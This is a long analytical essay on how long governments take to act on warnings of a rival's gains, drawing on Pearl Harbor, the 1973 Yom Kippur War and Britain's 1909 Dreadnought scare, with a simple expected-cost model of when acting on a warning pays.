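# The warning-response gap: how long governments take to act on evidence of a rival's gains, from Dreadnoughts to AI

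## What research on surprise says about warning and response

The warning-response gap is the time between a government's first credible evidence of a rival's gain and a response that has practical effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) reports that scholars of conflict prevention use the phrase for policymakers' tendency to ignore early warnings. Measuring the gap in days or years allows comparison between cases. Governments have faced such gaps over battleships, atomic bombs and satellites, and now face them over artificial intelligence, where a rival's progress may be fast and hard to see from outside.

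Most of the research deals with surprise attacks, which are a narrower and more sudden problem than a rival's gains. They are still a good place to start, because historians have reconstructed a few of these failures of warning or response almost hour by hour.

Intelligence services distinguish two kinds of warning. Strategic warning is evidence, given early enough to act on, that a rival is preparing an attack or gaining a dangerous capability. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving, so commanders can still prepare for the attack but political leaders have almost no time to decide what to do. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, argued in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind, and that the decision-maker has to hear it, know that he has heard it, and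 trust the people who gave it enough to act.

Between the evidence and the reply lie six stages:

1. Detection: someone in the government obtains credible evidence.
2. Assessment: analysts work out what it means.
3. Acceptance: leaders believe it.
4. Decision: leaders choose a reply.
5. Authorization: the reply gets the legal power and the money it needs.
6. Effect: the reply changes something in practice.

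The clock starts at detection, so the gap is the sum of the delays in the five stages that follow:

gap = assessment + acceptance + decision + authorization + effect

The rival's lead also includes whatever it did before anyone noticed and the years a country needs to build a chip plant or train a workforce, but neither is part of the gap. The gap is the sum of its stages, so speeding up one stage can save no more time than that stage takes. Getting a satellite photograph hours sooner is of little use if the appropriation takes two years.

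Researchers who study surprise attacks usually use a shorter chain. Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses one by the strategist Thomas Mahnken with four links: whether an intelligence service collects evidence of the enemy's action, whether analysts interpret it correctly, whether leaders act, and whether their action fits the danger. Law and money hardly appear in it, which is reasonable for an attack because the forces already exist and an order is enough to move them.

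### Disbelief, and the war of October 1973

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that governments get caught despite warnings from their intelligence services because political leaders disbelieve them. European leaders had many signals before the German offensive in the West. Stalin had abundant warning in 1941, but thought he could avert the attack by avoiding any defensive step that might look provocative. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, wrote in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and by then it is usually too late.

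Israel in 1973 is the standard example. The country kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, whom it would call up when its intelligence services warned of war. According to Copple, its planners assumed they would have 48 hours of unmistakable warning.

They had considerable evidence well before that. In late 1972 Egypt began acquiring more fighter aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles from the Soviet Union. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*, Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who informed for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, handed over the Egyptian army's plan for crossing the Suez Canal months before the war. The Independent writes that King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that war was imminent and that she ignored him.

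Israeli military intelligence, under Major General Eli Zeira, interpreted all this using an assumption Israelis called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack deep into Egypt. Zeira therefore watched the airfields and judged that the Egyptian air force could not act before the winter of 1973. But Egypt had dropped the opening air campaign from its plan. The Egyptian army had held an exercise near the canal every autumn since the late 1960s, so a surge of troops there at that time of year looked normal. About a week before the war, it called up four divisions of reservists, saying they were for the exercise, and then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 men.

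Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, were uneasy but accepted Zeira's judgment, partly because they trusted the "special means", taps on Arab communication lines that were meant to give timely warning. They asked Zeira whether he had switched the taps on. According to the Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whose account appears in The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*, Zeira said yes although he had not. If that is right, Dayan and Elazar were reassured by the lack of an alarm from taps that were switched off.

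Specific evidence came minutes before midnight on 5 October, Israeli time, when Marwan told the head of the Mossad in London that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that a telephone call woke Meir at 3:50 a.m., and that Marwan put the chance of attack at 99%, leaving 1% in case President Sadat changed his mind. (The Jerusalem Post reports that the message reached Tel Aviv at about 4:30 a.m.) At a meeting that began at 8 a.m., Dayan opposed mobilization because war was not certain, while Elazar wanted it at once. Meir sided with Elazar at about 9 a.m. The attack came at 2 p.m., four hours earlier than Marwan had said.

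About fourteen hours passed between Marwan's warning and the first shots. The warning took about four hours to reach Prime Minister Meir, and she and her ministers took about five more to accept it and decide how to respond. That left about five hours to mobilize the reservists. Had Meir ordered mobilization as soon as the telephone woke her, the army would still have had only ten of the 48 hours it had planned on. Most of the delay came from the assessment of evidence in the preceding weeks, not from the argument between Dayan and Elazar.

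The 1973 case bears on Betts's argument. Disbelief certainly caused the surprise, but the firmest disbeliever was the chief of military intelligence, and the politicians believed him. Meir overruled her defence minister about five hours after she received a specific warning from a source she trusted. *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973* (Mintz and Schneiderman, 2017) draws on the official transcripts of that morning's meetings and describes a shift from a group that thinks alike to one that splits over what to do.

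Leaders also had reasons to hesitate besides disbelief. Ikani notes that mobilization would have hurt the Israeli economy and might have pushed Egypt and Syria into preparing for war. The same morning, Meir and Dayan expected an attack within hours. They still turned down Elazar's proposal to strike first because they wanted American support, according to Tsoref in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*.

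### Was there a warning at Pearl Harbor?

Betts's thesis holds only if leaders had a real warning to disbelieve. Scholars have argued over whether US leaders had one before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941.

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor founded the field. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her theory that Americans had signals of the attack but did not see them amid the noise. On 27 November 1941 the Navy sent its commanders a war warning, but its analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Three days later the Japanese fleet changed its radio call signs, and then the carriers went silent. The Navy knew that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes but did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, two privates at an Army radar saw aircraft approaching, but the officer on duty assumed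 they were American bombers and told the privates to disregard them. Each of these signals seems significant in hindsight, but at the time each had an innocent or at least a different explanation.

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later and doubted that the Americans had any real warning of the Pearl Harbor attack. If he was right, leaders had no warning to disbelieve. Betts disputed Levite's argument in a review article, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989).

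Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also compares Pearl Harbor with Midway in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He finds that a warning works only if it is specific and the people who receive it are receptive. Admiral Nimitz had specific intelligence before Midway and believed it, whereas commanders before Pearl Harbor lacked such detail and were not inclined to expect a carrier raid. In *Constructing Cassandra* (2017), a joint review of Dahl's book and another, Burkett stresses that this contradicts Wohlstetter. In Dahl's account, the services had failed to collect the intelligence they needed, so better sorting of signals from noise would not have solved the problem.

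Burkett, a member of the CIA's History Staff, also objects that when leaders reject a warning, Dahl blames a lack of clarity or specificity in the warning. By that rule, the intelligence service is at fault whenever leaders ignore it, and the two conditions become impossible to tell apart. Dahl concedes that he may be setting the bar too high, but replies that the harm is just as great whether or not the analysts were right.

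Much of the disagreement is over how specific a warning has to be. Washington had warning ten days ahead that Japan was about to go to war, but nobody in authority had evidence that carriers would strike Hawaii that Sunday. American war games had opened with such a raid, and a rear admiral in Hawaii had described one in a memorandum in December 1940, but neither was evidence that one was coming. Levite and Dahl seem to have the stronger case on Pearl Harbor, and Betts on Stalin.

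Copple concludes from 1941 and 1973 that planners should write plans that start on ambiguous warning. US officers sort warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous", and many expect that an unambiguous warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. She recalls a planning session at which officers tried for more than ninety minutes to define "unambiguous" warning and ended further apart than they began. But a government that takes her advice will mobilize many times for wars that don't happen, because ambiguous warnings are far more common than wars.

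Ikani objects to how historians judge warnings a "success" or "failure" afterwards. She grades a warning on whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the message reached the right people, and whether they were willing to hear it. Each grade can be full success, near success, moderate success, significant failure or complete failure. A warning can do well on one criterion and badly on another. American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were accurate and highly detailed, and the White House accepted them, so she counts them a success although the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments received the same warnings but did not believe them, partly because they remembered Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

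October 1973 also rates as only a partial failure on such a scale. In his response to Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, the military historian Azar Gat points out that reports of the Syrian build-up led Israel to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, while military intelligence denied that Syria was heading for war. He argues that the Heights would have fallen without those tanks and the call-up that Marwan's message set off.

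### Hindsight and the missing successes

All of these theories are based on wars that began with a surprise. Scholars look back from those wars for warnings, and they always find some. Grabo observed that a post-mortem can draw on far more information than anyone could have used at the time, when analysts faced a flood of reports they could neither confirm nor refute. Judging an indicator's value also requires counting the times it appeared and no war followed. Egypt's autumn exercises, for example, passed without war every year until 1973.

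Successes drop out of the sample for a different reason. If a warning leads to an alert and the alert deters the attack, nothing happens, and nobody can prove that anything would have. The warning then looks like a false alarm, which is a warning that leads to a costly response to a danger that was absent or much smaller than feared. Dahl tried to include successes by listing 227 failed terrorist plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Jamie Sculerati, reviewing *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, doubted that the terrorist cases compare well with the military ones. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police officers building a case for court tend to set it aside.

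Gat found about a dozen cases in the twentieth century in which a state tried to open a war by surprise. Surprise succeeded in all of them, whatever the victim's intelligence structure or its leaders' personalities. If that is right, the particular blunders described in the literature explain less than they seem to. Zeira's Concept, for example, cannot explain why surprise worked in a dozen different wars. But the count may leave out attackers who called off their plans when they saw that the defender was alert, so it probably overstates how often surprise succeeds.

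Barnea responds with examples of warnings that helped. In one, the Mossad predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, and Israel stockpiled oil. The example is useful because Israel didn't have to mobilize an army, and it would have lost little by stockpiling oil if the prediction had been wrong.

### When waiting is rational

The language of disbelief suggests that a leader who hesitates is making a mistake. Often he is not. Acting on a warning has a cost, and a simple test compares that cost with what the action would save. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the loss that early action would avoid if it is true, and C the cost of acting. Acting early pays when

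p × L > C

Suppose a mobilization costs $1 billion and would avoid $8 billion of losses if an attack came. Mobilizing is then worthwhile once the probability of attack exceeds 12.5%. A leader who waits until attack is "more likely than not" is using a threshold four times too high. Grabo makes the same point about Pearl Harbor. She thought that even a 10% probability of attack would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet.

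Where does p come from? Say that an attack is coming in 5% of autumns, that the intelligence service raises the alarm in 80% of those, and that it also raises the alarm in 10% of the quiet ones. By Bayes' rule the chance that a given alarm is true is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135, or about 30%

The expected saving is 30% of $8 billion, or about $2.4 billion. This is well above the cost, so the government should mobilize even though seven in ten alarms are false.

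If leaders conclude after several false alarms that the service raises one in 40% of quiet autumns, the same calculation puts the chance of attack after a warning at 0.040 / 0.420, or about 9.5%. The expected saving falls to about $0.76 billion, below the cost, so the rational choice is to do nothing, even though the enemy is as dangerous as before and the service still catches 80% of real attacks. Even leaders who reason correctly are subject to this cry-wolf effect. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so warnings that were valid when informants gave them turned out false. When he attacked on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had not alerted their forces. An attacker can also cause the effect deliberately, as Egypt did with its exercises.

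Leaders can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that a day's delay would settle the matter for certain, but would reduce what mobilization can save by an amount D. Waiting spares the government the cost of a false alarm, which has probability 1 − p, and it forfeits D if the warning is true. So waiting is better when

(1 − p) × C > p × D

With p at 30% and C at $1 billion, that holds if the day costs less than about $2.3 billion. It does not hold if the reservists need 48 hours and the enemy is ten hours away.

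Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model this choice formally. In each period an analyst updates the probabilities of the enemy's possible states, projects when the crisis will break, and either issues an alert or waits for the next signal. Each type of alert has a cost and a minimum lead time, and an alert issued with less than that time remaining counts as a failure. They apply the model to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and conclude that the radio silence of the Japanese carriers carried considerable information. A Navy intelligence officer in Hawaii had taken it to mean that the ships were still in home waters. The probabilities of the different attacks stayed fairly low, but the consequences were grave enough that such reasoning would have been useful to commanders.

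Having several types of alert lets a government act on weaker evidence. If a partial step costs a tenth as much as mobilization and saves half as much, it is worth taking once the probability of war reaches 2.5%, instead of 12.5%. Israel's army took a step of this kind when it sent an extra hundred tanks to the Golan while its own intelligence branch thought war unlikely.

The test's weak spot is C, the cost of acting. Mobilizing may deter an attack, but it may also provoke one. Grabo warned of pre-emptive strikes and of two states drifting into a war that neither wanted. Nobody can put a dollar value on that risk, so a leader who would rather do nothing can make C as large as he likes.

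### From attacks to slow gains in capability

On 7 October 2023, Hamas broke through the border between Gaza and Israel. Israeli intelligence had held a copy of the attack plan for about a year, and officers had watched Hamas rehearse parts of it. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz writes in Military Strategy Magazine that officials hardly disputed the reports but doubted that Hamas could carry out the attack. Days before the raid, Israeli analysts judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in a few places, but it breached about thirty. Wirtz sees this as an example of the intelligence historian Michael Handel's risk paradox, in which a riskier operation seems less likely to the victim and therefore becomes less risky.

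Here the error concerned a rival's capability, which makes the case closer to that of a new weapon or technology. Handel also wrote about technological surprise, which he defined as the advantage one side gains from a new weapon, or a new use of a known one, when the other side either does not know of it or has no countermeasure ready. By this definition, a government can know all about a weapon and still be surprised, because countermeasures take time to develop and it started late.

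Unlike an attack, a slow gain has no date. The question of whether Egypt would attack in 1973 was settled by 2 p.m. on 6 October, but the question of whether a rival is pulling ahead in some technology may stay open for years, and the cabinet seldom faces a deadline for deciding. Each month of delay loses very little, so D is small and, under the rule for waiting, waiting looks right every month. But the rule assumed that the delay would settle the question. If next month's evidence is as ambiguous as this month's, waiting has achieved nothing, and the small losses add up to a large one.

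Leaders may also accept the danger and still not respond. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), the political scientist Randall Schweller called this underbalancing, meaning a state's failure to respond to a growing threat in time or in proportion. Balance-of-power theories expect states to arm or find allies when a rival grows. Schweller thought these theories overlook domestic politics, because somebody at home has to bear the expense and political risk of a response. He named four conditions for a state to respond. To be willing, it needs elites who agree on the threat and what to do about it, and who are not split into factions that fear each other more than the foreign rival. To be able, it needs a society cohesive enough to bear the burden and a government secure enough to impose it.

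In this account, a divided society leaves its government vulnerable, and a vulnerable government avoids asking for taxes or conscription. Elite factions then judge each proposed response by who gains from it at home. They can no longer agree on a policy, so the state does too little or takes several half-measures that work against one another. The main cases are Britain and France in the 1930s. In France, parts of the right feared the left at home more than they feared Germany.

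Betts places the delay at acceptance, before leaders believe the warning. Schweller places most of it later, at decision and authorization, when many leaders already believe it. A sharper warning would shorten those later stages very little.

The term "underbalancing" is also prone to hindsight bias, because historians apply it after the threat has proved real. In a false alarm such as Britain's naval scare of 1909, the same quarrels among elites would have saved the country a good deal of money. A divided government may also be holding back deliberately, in the hope that an ally will pay. Comparing the dates of ministers' statements with the dates of government action can help to distinguish disbelief from deadlock. Betts's explanation fits better if ministers deny the danger until the week in which they act, and Schweller's fits better if they proclaim it in parliament but the money follows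 two years later.

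## Britain's naval scare of 1909

In October 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had promised shipyards the contracts for two large warships about six months ahead of its published timetable. Five months later the government asked Parliament for four battleships of the newest type and for the power to order four more. This was quick for a peacetime democracy deciding on its most expensive weapons. But the Admiralty had greatly overestimated the danger, fearing that Germany would have 17 or even 21 such ships by the spring of 1912, when it actually had ten.

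In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, an 18,000-ton battleship with turbine engines and a main armament made up entirely of big guns. It outclassed every battleship then afloat, and all ships built on the same plan came to be called Dreadnoughts. Politicians usually included the Invincibles, which were large, fast cruisers, when they counted Dreadnoughts. The new type hurt Britain most, because Britain's great lead at sea consisted of older ships. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, British policy since 1889 had been the two-power standard, a fleet larger than the next two navies combined. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), expected that one day only Dreadnoughts would count.

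Germany built its fleet under a published law. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) explains that the navy bill of 1906 set a rate of three large ships a year, and the bill of 1908 raised it to four for the next four years. The yards normally received their contracts after the financial year began on 1 April. Anyone who knew how long a ship took to build could therefore work out the size of the German fleet years ahead.

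How quickly a country could build battleships depended less on the hulls than on the guns and their mountings, the heavy revolving machinery inside each turret. A yard could finish a hull sooner than an ordnance works could finish its turrets. McKenna told the Commons that fewer factories made guns, mountings and armour because these had no use except in war, while shipyards and engine works also served merchant shipping.

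Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows how closely the Admiralty watched Germany's supply of gun turrets, which limited how fast it could finish battleships. In October 1906 Commander Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported that six German yards could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship within two years. Officials in London were not alarmed, because the yards could only build that fast if they received turrets at the same rate. But Krupp, the Essen armaments firm that made the turrets, was expanding. When Dumas visited in August 1907, he saw two workshops under construction, each with a ground floor of 22,000 square metres.

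In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that once the new plant was running, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty report two months earlier had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after the order. Because Slade had estimated only what Germany could do, his figures gave the Admiralty no reason to ask for more ships as long as Germany kept to its timetable.

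### The warning, July 1908 to March 1909

On 23 July 1908 the American naval attaché in Berlin reported that the Germans were thinking of laying down an extra battleship that year, although the budget had no money for it. On 4 August Dumas, then in his last days as British attaché, saw Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy. Months later, Dumas wrote that he had told Fisher the Germans were starting some of the next year's ships early to give their yards work during a slump. A letter from Fisher to McKenna on 14 August supports this late account. Fisher mentioned a report that the Germans would lay down an extra Dreadnought because their dockyards were slack, and added that the Admiralty ought to know the truth by November.

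Dumas's explanation turned out to be largely right. It was also reassuring, because a yard that starts early to keep its men employed has no need to finish early. The explanation does not appear in the assessments Seligmann quotes from the following autumn and winter.

Captain Herbert Heath, who succeeded Dumas, toured the German ports in August. On 13 October the newspaper Berliner Tageblatt reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme, and Heath promptly confirmed this in a private letter to Slade. On 21 October he formally reported that the yards seemed certain to have the contracts, at least six months earlier than usual and before the German parliament had voted the money. That day Slade wrote that if Germany started its ships six months early, he saw no reason why it could not complete them in little more than two years. The Admiralty assessed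 the news within about a week of Heath's private letter, but its assessment was wrong.

By winter the Schichau yard at Danzig, the main object of British suspicion, had refused to let Heath in. The Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer now a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. In late February 1909 Blohm & Voss let him into the commercial half of its Hamburg yard. He could see from there that the firm had laid down no extra warship, though its plating shop looked busier than its known orders could explain. Schichau turned him away too, so he walked out onto the rough ice in front of its yard. He reported that Schichau had launched a small cruiser early and begun the keel of a large battleship on the empty slip, a month before the contract was due.

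H. H. Mulliner, the best-known informant in the affair, had less to do with it. He managed Coventry Ordnance Works, which made gun mountings and had invested in a plant for heavy guns. The plant stood idle, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account hostile to the arms trade. In May 1906 he told the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was installing machinery that could only be meant for a large increase in guns and mountings. Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, noted that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty had known of the extensions since 1905. When Mulliner sent more news in July 1908, Slade compared it with Dumas's reports and found nothing new.

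Arming All Sides gives Mulliner far more influence. He met the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, at 10 Downing Street on 3 March 1909 and told him about Krupp, and the government published its enlarged naval estimates ten days later. But the outline of the programme was already in the newspapers. Cables from London dated 26 February, preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, report that two London dailies expected the cabinet to stop at four ships and reserve the power to add more. Mulliner may have strengthened someone's resolve at Downing Street, but the terms of the deal predated his visit.

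Jackson and Slade sensibly checked the claims of an informant with a commercial interest against other sources. They were less cautious with Dawson, although his employer, Vickers, stood to gain from a bigger navy just as Coventry did. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background, which is a poor reason to trust him. A better reason is that much of what he reported agreed with reports from Heath, who had no commercial interest.

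### The fight in the cabinet

McKenna was an unlikely advocate of battleships. He had been a strict economizer as Financial Secretary to the Treasury, and Asquith had sent him to the Admiralty in April 1908 to resist the admirals' demands. By 3 January 1909 Fisher was telling the King that McKenna had changed from an extreme "little Navy" man into an "ultra" big-navy one. Seligmann argues that McKenna risked his career by changing his position, and takes this as proof that McKenna found the intelligence convincing.

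McKenna had partly changed his mind earlier, though. In a letter dated 5 May 1908, eleven weeks before the first rumour from Berlin, Fisher boasted that McKenna would eat his words and accept a big programme for 1909. The German navy law of that year may already have persuaded McKenna that Britain had to build more. The autumn's reports then gave him a reason to ask for six ships, and later for eight.

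The cabinet's "economists", led by David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, opposed him and thought four ships more than sufficient. The Liberals had promised peace, retrenchment and social reform, and every extra battleship competed with old-age pensions for money. Lloyd George dismissed the intelligence as "contractors' gossip". Whether he disbelieved it or was acting on domestic politics is hard to tell, because a chancellor who doesn't want to pay for ships has a motive to doubt the evidence for them.

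On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the naval officers on the Board of Admiralty, signed a statement that the German acceleration was real, and let it be known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. Four days later Sir Alfred Winsloe, the Fourth Sea Lord, described this "ultimatum" in a private letter and gave the figures behind it: 17 German Dreadnoughts by April 1912, and possibly 21. The threat added no evidence, but it made refusal much more dangerous for the cabinet, because a government that lost its entire naval board over the country's safety would have had trouble surviving.

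On 23 February Asquith met McKenna, Lloyd George, the foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey and Admiral Jellicoe in his rooms at the House of Commons. Two days later Fisher was still writing to the King's private secretary that the navy would not accept only four ships. The cabinet eventually agreed to build four at once and four more if they proved necessary. This gave the admirals a way to get eight, while ministers who wanted to limit spending could say they had held the programme to four.

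The compromise also made practical sense. The government asked for authority to order guns, mountings and armour for the second group during the year, before anyone laid a keel. These parts took longest to make, so ordering them early let the navy keep the later ships on schedule without committing itself to the hulls.

### The debate and the campaign for eight

McKenna presented the estimates on 16 March 1909. According to Hansard (1909), the record of debates in Parliament, he admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. A year before, it had expected nine German Dreadnoughts by early 1911. McKenna now added the four ships of the 1909–10 programme, for which he understood the yards were already collecting material, and the four due under the programme after that:

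9 + 4 + 4 = 17

Germany would reach that total in the autumn of 1912 if it started the last four on time, and by April 1912 if it started them early. Britain would then have 16 ships, or 20 with the conditional four.

Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Opposition, thought this forecast too low. He believed that Germany had laid down eight ships in 1908 and would have 21 by April 1912 if it laid down eight more in 1909. On his most alarming assumption, it would have 25. He assumed that each ship, British or German, would take two years to build. He and McKenna also disagreed about whether the four disputed ships had been laid down. According to Balfour's information, the Germans had laid them down in November, but McKenna would say only that Germany would officially declare them laid down on 1 April.

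Balfour also thought Britain had lost its ability to build warships faster than its rivals. In the past, it could wait until a rival laid down a ship, then start a slightly better one and finish at the same time, so a late warning did no harm. He argued that without this advantage, a wrong decision that week could not be corrected for three or four years.

Asquith replied that the government had been greatly surprised to learn in November that Germany was hastening four ships. Germany had since said it would not accelerate further, and the government planned the British programme on the assumption that Germany would keep its word. By the end of the debate, McKenna had lowered his estimate. United Press Association's *Naval Rivalry*, a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper that week, reports him as saying that the Germans were collecting material and armaments for only two of the four ships.

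Outside Parliament, however, campaigners demanded eight dreadnoughts. George Wyndham, the Conservative member for Dover, coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the music halls took it up. Cesario (2016) uses the term "directed navalism" for joint agitation by senior naval officers, newspaper correspondents and members of Parliament. The cabinet had already settled the first four ships in private, so the campaign could affect only the decision on the second four.

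On 26 July McKenna announced that the government would build the second four ships, doubling the British programme. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* (1909), he gave different grounds from those he had given in March. He now counted only one German ship laid down ahead of its programme year, down from the four that ministers had claimed in March, but he added that Germany's allies, Italy and Austria, had each announced four ships of the latest type. Arthur Lee, speaking for the Opposition, pointed out that the second four were supposed to depend on German acceleration and that McKenna had not said how far it had gone. Lee wanted the ships even sooner, so he did not press the point as a reason to refuse them. The Commons approved by 290 votes to 98.

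### Paying for the ships

The Admiralty placed no orders for the ships until more than four months after the July decision. McKenna told the Commons the following March that it had ordered the guns and mountings in December 1909 and January 1910, and the hulls, machinery and armour in January (Hansard, 1910). He had promised the ships by the end of March 1912, and the Admiralty allowed up to 28 months from the first order to commissioning. Allowing the full 28 months, the first orders were due by the end of November 1909. The cabinet had therefore decided four months before it had to, and the Admiralty ordered at almost the last safe moment.

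The March 1909 estimates contained no money for the second four ships. McKenna promised to request a supplementary estimate, an extra vote of money during the year, if any bills came due. In July Lee objected that contractors might have to advance the money in the meantime and that taxpayers would then pay more for the ships. He also argued that if the Admiralty ordered them at once, it could lay the keels by November and have the ships ready by November 1911. In March 1910 McKenna asked for £457,000 for the four ships, of which £208,000 was for gun mountings and only £85,000 for hulls.

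Deferring the ships moved most of their cost into the next financial year. The navy estimates rose by £2.8 million to about £35 million in 1909–10, and to £40.6 million the year after (Hansard, 1910). Spending on new construction rose by about half, from £8.75 million to £13.25 million. To pay for ships and pensions, Lloyd George proposed new taxes in his "people's budget" of 1909. The House of Lords rejected it on 30 November, which led to a constitutional crisis and an election in January 1910.

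The crisis does not seem to have changed the timetable. The Admiralty placed its first orders for the second four about a week after the Lords' vote and the rest by the end of January. Parliament voted naval spending separately from the taxes to fund it, so the navy could order ships while the two Houses fought over those taxes. Financial convenience may have mattered more earlier, when ministers chose December over July.

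### Seventeen forecast, ten built

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German naval office, told the Reichstag in March 1909 that Germany would have only 13 Dreadnoughts and Invincibles in the autumn of 1912. At the end of the month he admitted that his office had promised two contracts in the autumn of 1908, one to Schichau for the battleship later named Oldenburg and one to Blohm & Voss for the battle cruiser Goeben. He said his office had wanted a better price, and Schichau had started early to keep its workmen. The yards would get no money until the Reichstag voted it, and he expected the ships 36 months after 1 April 1909.

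Seligmann distinguishes the Admiralty's intelligence from the conclusion it drew. The report that Germany had promised contracts early was true. It came from several sources, and Tirpitz himself confirmed it. But the Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Neither the Oldenburg nor the Goeben entered service ahead of schedule.

Building time accounts for the whole difference between the forecast and what happened. McKenna's figures imply that he assumed Germany could build a ship in about 30 months, but German yards needed 36 to 40. At that pace, even if Germany had begun all four disputed ships in November 1908, it would have finished them between November 1911 and March 1912, for a total of 13. It could have reached 17 that spring only by also starting the next year's ships early and building them faster than it had ever built any similar ship. Germany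 actually had ten by then according to Seligmann, or nine according to Arming All Sides.

The Admiralty made this mistake although it had studied German industry for years. It was right that Krupp was removing the bottleneck in guns and mountings. But a combine of Krupp and the Dillingen works, which had a monopoly, supplied almost all the German navy's armour plate and usually delivered it late. Tirpitz's office caused more delay by changing designs in haste and by failing or postponing inspections. Surviving Admiralty papers show little awareness of either problem. British attachés had toured the workshops and been impressed. Naval intelligence also followed press notices of German launchings and completions, but the surviving papers do not make clear how it estimated building times.

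Some members of Parliament grew suspicious quite early. On 2 March 1910 a government supporter named Lough said he believed that Germany had two Dreadnoughts and could have no more than five that year, whereas Balfour had forecast 13 by December. Two weeks later the Admiralty gave the Commons the official German completion dates (Hansard, 1910). The date for both of the early ships was 8 April 1912, almost exactly 36 months after the official contract date. When a member asked whether the government's own information agreed, the government replied that it had to accept the official dates. By then the Admiralty had ordered all eight British ships.

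### Did the Admiralty invent the danger?

Some historians have suspected that the Admiralty acted in bad faith, or at least on very thin evidence. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion. Nicholas Lambert charged more broadly that the pre-war Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for money and political advantage. Seligmann replies with documents not meant for the public. Slade noted in his diary in October 1908 that Germany intended to lay down eight ships in little more than a year, and Winsloe privately gave a fellow officer the same figures that the Admiralty was giving ministers.

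That evidence makes deliberate invention very unlikely. Some of Seligmann's other evidence is weaker. He cites an internal Admiralty handbook of January 1913 that described the two contracts as "conditionally allotted in Autumn 1908", but Tirpitz had admitted this, so the entry shows only that the Admiralty still believed the part of the warning that was true. Seligmann also concedes that Fisher changed his arguments to suit the moment, and judges him by his conduct instead. The admirals could both believe the warning and welcome it. They had wanted more battleships since 1907 and had little reason to look for flaws in a forecast that supported them.

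Tirpitz made matters worse by always denying that he ordered ships ahead of schedule. Once the Admiralty found that he had, it stopped believing his other assurances, including the accurate one that the ships would not be finished early. Fisher told a royal secretary that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Seligmann thinks the Admiralty was prudent to assume the worst. Comparing the harm from each possible mistake supports his view, since losing command of the sea would have been far worse than owning four unnecessary battleships.

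### How fast was the reply?

The gap can be dated from Heath's formal report of 21 October 1908, which followed his private letter to Slade by about a week.

| Stage | What happened | Date | Days since Heath's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Slade concludes that Germany can finish early | 21 October 1908 | 0 |
| Acceptance | Sea Lords sign their statement | 15 January 1909 | 86 |
| Decision | Government asks Parliament for four ships, plus four | 16 March 1909 | 146 |
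| Effect | Navy orders the first two ships | March 1909 | about 150 |
| Second decision | Government commits itself to the other four | 26 July 1909 | 278 |
| Second effect | Navy places the first orders for them | early December 1909 | about 410 |

Counting from Dumas's talk with Fisher would add 78 days. Either way, most of the first five months went on persuading ministers, and once they agreed, the money and the orders followed within weeks. Parliament heard nothing official until March, and Lee called the months of silence "unaccountable inaction". But the Admiralty drew up its estimates every winter and presented them in March, so news that arrived in October was well timed. If it had arrived in April, the government's programme for the year would already have been fixed.

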